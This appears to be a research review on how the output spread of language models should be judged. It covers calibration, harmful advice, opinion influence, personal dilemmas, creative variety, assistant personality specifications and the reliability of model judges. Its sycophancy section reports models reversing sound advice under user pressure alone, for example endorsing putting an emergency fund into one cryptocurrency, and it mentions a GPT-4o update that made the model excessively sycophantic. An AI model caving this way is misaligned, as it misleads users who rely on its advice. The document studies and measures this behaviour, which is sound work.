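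Wagner and Abend also object to the random draw itself, because a model that matched the survey would confidently tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat. They prefer a single response that says most people believe the Earth is round, that the evidence supports them, and that a minority disagrees. This response contains the same information about public opinion without misleading anyone.

The same reasoning applies when the facts are uncertain. If the evidence gives a 30% chance of a recession, a model should tell every user "about 30%". Predicting a recession in 30% of conversations and no recession in the rest would give every user false certainty. The right tests are accuracy and calibration. A model is calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Repeated answers should agree on the facts, although their explanations can differ.

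### Harmful and manipulative dispositions

If 5% of people would tell a jealous user to secretly read a partner's messages, a model that matched the public would give that advice in one conversation out of 20. Sorensen and colleagues list this as a limitation of distributional pluralism, under which a model often repeats common opinions even when they are harmful. They suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers. Here, the developer would remove the harmful answer and divide its 5% among the others.

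Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, also put safety, law and privacy ahead of any balancing of views. They criticise training that sums different goals into a single reward, because a high score for helpfulness can then make up for a serious violation, which a firm limit would not allow.

Someone still has to decide which answers are unreasonable, and unpopular advice isn't necessarily harmful. Advice to quit a secure job may be impulsive, but it is right for some people. If developers removed every answer that raters disliked, they would also remove legitimate minority views.

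A model that gives advice should be tested on how often its responses are harmful, and averages are of little use when such responses are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 responses with no harmful ones. Research on fraud or extremism instead needs simulated people who behave badly as often as real people do. The leading models predicted answers to SimBench's Machiavellianism questionnaire poorly, which suggests that they may not simulate such people accurately.

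### The case for matching the public on contested values

Evidence alone can't settle many moral and political questions. The main argument for matching the public's spread of answers to them is that one assistant can influence millions of people. Suppose 60% of a population supports a law and 40% opposes it, and one person in ten adopts whatever view the assistant expresses. If the assistant always supports the law, support rises to 64% (0.9 × 60% + 10%). After ten rounds it reaches 86%. If the assistant instead supports the law in 60% of conversations, support stays at 60%.

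Taubenfeld and colleagues found that different companies' models lean the same way on personal dilemmas, so competition between assistants may not reduce this influence. A wish for consistency can explain why one model keeps giving the same answer, but not why separate models give similar ones. Sorensen and colleagues add that exposure to varied ideas improves deliberation, and that unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

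### The case against

The person asking sees only one of those conversations. Two users with the same question could get opposite recommendations by chance, and neither would learn that the other recommendation existed. Wagner and Abend argue that sampling hides disagreement in this way even if every opinion is legitimate. Wu and Bodhwani note that a model can match a population without giving an appropriate response to any particular user.

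Popularity also doesn't justify a view. If most people in a country want to restrict a religious minority's rights, a model that matches their answers will usually recommend restrictions. Matching also requires a specific population, and a general assistant has no obvious one.

A third objection is that users value consistency. Someone who asks the same question twice and gets opposite answers has reason to distrust both.

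These objections apply to choosing a side at random, not to the goal of avoiding one-sided influence. An assistant could also avoid pushing the whole public one way by explaining both sides of the law to everyone, provided it persuaded equal numbers in each direction. The argument about influence is therefore a strong reason to measure whether an assistant leans to one side, but a weaker reason to make it choose sides at random.

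### Presenting several views or following the user's values

Developers' published rules favour presenting several views. In its rulebook for ChatGPT, OpenAI calls for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources" (TechRadar, *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*). Anthropic instructs Claude not to volunteer political opinions and to be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing a view as convincingly as its supporters would. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness in Anthropic's own evaluation.

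Presenting several views can create false balance if a response gives a fringe position as much space as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. An evaluation would then need to check whether the stated shares are accurate, as well as which views the response covers. A balanced response may still disappoint a user who wants a recommendation.

Steerable pluralism requires a model to follow the user's stated values, which lets it give a recommendation without claiming that everyone shares them. Developers still have to decide which values a model may follow, and a model that infers a user's values from a demographic label may produce a stereotype.

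Bao and colleagues recommend choosing between these approaches case by case. A model should ask for missing information that would change its answer. If people would still disagree after learning all the facts, it should present several positions, adapt to a legitimate context or refer the decision to a process that includes the people affected. In a pilot with 91 synthetic prompts and four models, only 13.7% of responses met their standard fully, and 27.2% met it at least partly. The researchers designed the prompts to demonstrate these failures, so the figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

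### Giving minority views more than their share

Neither a majority vote nor a proportional draw protects people who have more at stake than others. Sorensen and colleagues describe evaluations that use a "jury", a chosen group of people whose ratings decide which response is best. The jury doesn't have to mirror the population. For example, an online community setting its moderation rules could give extra places on the jury to members who face the most harassment.

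The formula for combining ratings can also favour those who are worst off. If u_i is the rating from person i and n is the number of people, one family of formulas is

w = ((1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

A higher α gives more weight to low ratings. At α = 0 the formula is the ordinary average, at α = 1 it becomes the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit it approaches the lowest rating. In this invented example, ten people rate two responses from 1 to 10:

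| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine people give 10 and one gives 1 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 1 |
| All ten people give 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The ordinary average favours the response that one person strongly dislikes, while the other two settings favour the response that everyone finds acceptable. Choosing α is therefore a moral decision. The method also assumes that a rating of 8 means the same thing from one person as from another. At high values of α, one person with extreme ratings can decide the result.

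### Disagreement inside a conversation

A model can match the distribution of public opinion exactly while telling each user only what they already think. If half of users support a law and half oppose it, a model that agrees with each of them supports the law in half of its answers. Its total variation distance from public opinion is zero, even though it has shown no user a different view.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that pluralism is a property of the conversation more than of a model's pooled answers, because a user encounters the distribution of responses given that user's stated view. It says a model should acknowledge the limits of the view it expresses (scoping), point out when other reasonable views conflict with the user's (signalling), and change its position only for good reasons (repair).

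Their Pluralistic Repair Score measures how a model responds when a user insists without offering new evidence or arguments:

score = average of S × G × R

S is 1 if the response includes scoping and 0 otherwise, and G is scored the same way for signalling. R is 1 if the model changes its position for a good reason or justifies keeping it, 0.5 if its reasons are mixed, and 0 if it gives in to pressure. The three terms are multiplied, so the response scores zero if any of them is zero.

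In one example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The model explains the risks, the user replies that it's too cautious, and the model says that going ahead "makes sense". Pooling the two responses would show both caution and encouragement, but the user only saw the model reverse its advice after an objection.

The researchers wrote 198 conversations of this kind on subjects including health, money and relationships. Three independent people coded the responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received all the prompts and GPT-4o received 100 of them:

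| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that moved towards the user's view | 73% | 81% |
| Changes of position made for good reasons | 18% | 11% |
| Changes of position made under pressure alone | 49% | 62% |
| Average repair score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Both models did best on questions with checkable facts and worst on personal and professional ones. The study is small, and newer models have replaced both. Some results are also hard to interpret, because the user's claim was broadly correct in a third of the conversations, so moving towards it was not always a mistake. Coders also had to count unclear cases as giving in, which probably overstates how often the models gave in, although the researchers conclude the opposite.

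Claude's average score also conflicts with the formula. Only 11.6% of its second responses included scoping, and the rest should score zero, so the average can't exceed 0.116. The table's percentages are therefore better evidence than the scores.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also ask who decides which reasons are good. Some people would accept only published research, while others would accept personal experience or religious tradition, so disagreement about values leads to disagreement about how to score the model. They suggest reporting a range of judgements, stating the standard used, or choosing coders who reflect the model's users.

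### Personal dilemmas

Advice on a personal dilemma should depend on the user's aims and circumstances. Suppose half of a population would take a risky new job because they value adventure, and half would refuse because they value security. An adviser that follows each user's values will recommend the job to half of its users. In terms of the law of total variance, all the variance in its advice is between users, and none is within repeated answers to the same user.

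This suggests two tests. The advice should stay the same when a tester repeats a request and change when the tester changes a relevant fact or value. The cryptocurrency example calls for a third test, in which the advice should stay the same when the user only becomes more insistent.

Comparing a model's answers with the public's is still useful for finding mistakes. When nearly everyone prefers one action, a model that recommends the other needs a good reason. Comparing answers across many dilemmas can also reveal a general leaning that a user asking about a single dilemma would have no way to notice. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models encouraged people to express their emotions in cases where human raters preferred composure.

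The hardest case is when a user insists on a recommendation but gives no relevant values. Choosing at random would keep the population's spread, while always recommending the same option would be consistent but push everyone the same way. A model can reduce the problem by stating which consideration decided its recommendation, so that users who weigh it differently can choose the other option.

### Tastes and creative work

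A model that predicts how a market will receive a novel should reproduce the spread of readers' ratings, including those from readers who hate it. A model that recommends a novel to one reader should follow that reader's taste, because a popular novel may be a bad choice for them.

For creative writing, the human distribution is a useful comparison but need not be the target. If 40% of people would compare time to a river, a model that matched them would use that cliché in 40% of its answers. Someone who asks for ten ideas probably wants more variety than ten people would give. An author finishing a series may want less variety, because the new chapter has to sound like the earlier ones.

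Jain and colleagues had a model identify the type of request, then told it what to vary, such as a story's genre or point of view. This made creative responses more varied while keeping answers to single-answer questions the same. They also argue that the supposed conflict between variety and quality may come from measuring both the same way for every task. A suitable test counts the responses that users would consider different and rates their quality separately, since nonsense would also add variety.

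### An assistant's own personality

Some people are rude, dishonest or easily offended. An assistant that drew its personality from the population would be unpleasant to some of its users, so evaluations usually compare its personality with the character its developer intended. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) says the company wants Claude to be honest, thoughtful and caring, and compares it to a person with good values who is very good at their job. Anthropic's post introducing the document, *Claude’s new constitution*, calls it "the final authority" on how Claude should behave.

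The test is whether a model follows its specification across many situations. *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against such specifications. It notes that OpenAI's covers traits such as empathy and "rational optimism" as well as safety rules, but that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o still made the model excessively sycophantic. The assistant's honesty should not vary with the setting, but its tone can, since a joke that suits a party invitation would be cruel in a reply about a bereavement.

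A specification records what a company wants, which may differ from what the public would choose. Anthropic argues that publishing the specification lets people tell intended behaviour from mistakes. Surveys could also show which traits users want in an assistant, as distinct from the traits they have themselves.

### Scores from a model judge

When a model scores essays or other models' answers, its scores should vary with the quality of the work but not when it scores the same work again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates these two sources of variation by having two judge models score answers to 29 questions 50 times each. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in scores, and random variation between repeats accounted for 44.7%. A single score had a margin of error of 1.2 points, while competing answers differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points on average. Averaging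 36 scores would reduce the margin to 0.2 points.

Averaging doesn't help if the judge compresses the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models score drawings from the clock-drawing test, which clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment. Scores run from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The models often gave 1 to drawings that deserved 0, and 4 to drawings that deserved 5. Showing GPT-5 thirty examples that covered every score did not remove the problem.

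This error does not show up in a common measure, the share of scores within one point of the human score. GPT-5 met that standard on 92% of drawings, about the same as an image model trained on the human scores (91%). A judge that changed every 0 to 1 and every 5 to 4, and made no other mistakes, would meet it every time, but its SD ratio would be 0.74 on a set with equal numbers of each score.

Compression can also happen near one end of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges often gave good answers more than 8 out of 10 and worse answers only slightly less, which produced many ties. Compression also depends on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS models used much of a ten-point scale to score solutions to research-level mathematics problems, while two Qwen models gave most solutions close to 10.

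It is easy to overestimate how much models compress scores toward the middle. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian exam essays from 0 to 1,000. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. But some essays land in the weakest fifth only because their human marker was unusually harsh, so a fair second marker would also score them higher. Sunkavalli therefore used four sets of English essays that each had two human markers, sorted the essays by one marker's scores, and compared the models' scores with the other marker's. Compression was clear in two sets, absent in one and reversed in the fourth.

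A model judge can also exaggerate differences. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares a model judge with one human on 20 pairs of computer programs. They largely agreed on the ranking, but the judge reported a gap 2.8 times as large. With only one human rater, it is impossible to tell which was wrong.

Correlation doesn't detect errors of this kind, because it stays the same when every score is doubled or lowered by 100. Sunkavalli's judges had similar correlations with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), yet the strictest and most lenient differed by 219 points on average. Adjusting each judge with 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, and rescaling the scores as well reduced it to 154. For one strict judge, the adjustment cut the share of essays wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another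 16%.

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) recommend first checking that a judge's scores stay consistent under trivial changes to the prompt, such as typing errors. They then use the scores to estimate the quality of each work and compare the judge with people. The ratio between the judge's and people's ranges of estimated quality shows whether the judge distinguishes works as broadly as people do. The Wasserstein distance also detects a judge that is too strict or too lenient overall.

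These tests need a named reference group of human raters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those from two panels. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowd workers. The crowd workers' combined ratings were reliable, so random error doesn't explain the difference. The natural reference group is trained examiners for marking exams, but it may be the crowd for predicting which summaries the public will like.

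### The reference, spread and test for each case

| Trait and role | Reference | Spread wanted | Fitting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trait, when simulating a population | The named population | The human spread, within groups as well as overall | Distance from human answers, beside a noise floor |
| Facts, when informing a user | The evidence | None in the facts, with uncertainty stated in the answer | Accuracy and calibration |
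| Harmful dispositions, when advising | Limits set by safety and law | None beyond those limits | Rate of harmful responses, with an upper confidence limit |
| Contested values, when advising | The reasonable views people hold, or the user's stated values | Several views within one response, and little random variation between responses | Coverage, accuracy of stated shares, and behaviour under pressure |
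| Personal dilemmas, when advising | The user's aims and circumstances | Between users who differ, not between repeats | Change a relevant fact, repeat the request, then add pressure |
| Tastes, when recommending | The user's own taste | Between users | Accuracy for each user |
| Creative work, when writing | The request, with human writing for comparison | Often more than people show | Number of meaningfully different responses, with quality rated separately |
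| The assistant's own personality | The developer's published specification | Little in character, more in tone | Adherence to the specification across situations |
| Quality, when scoring work | A named panel of suitable raters | As wide as the real differences between works, and none between repeats | SD ratio and average error across works, plus repeat scoring |
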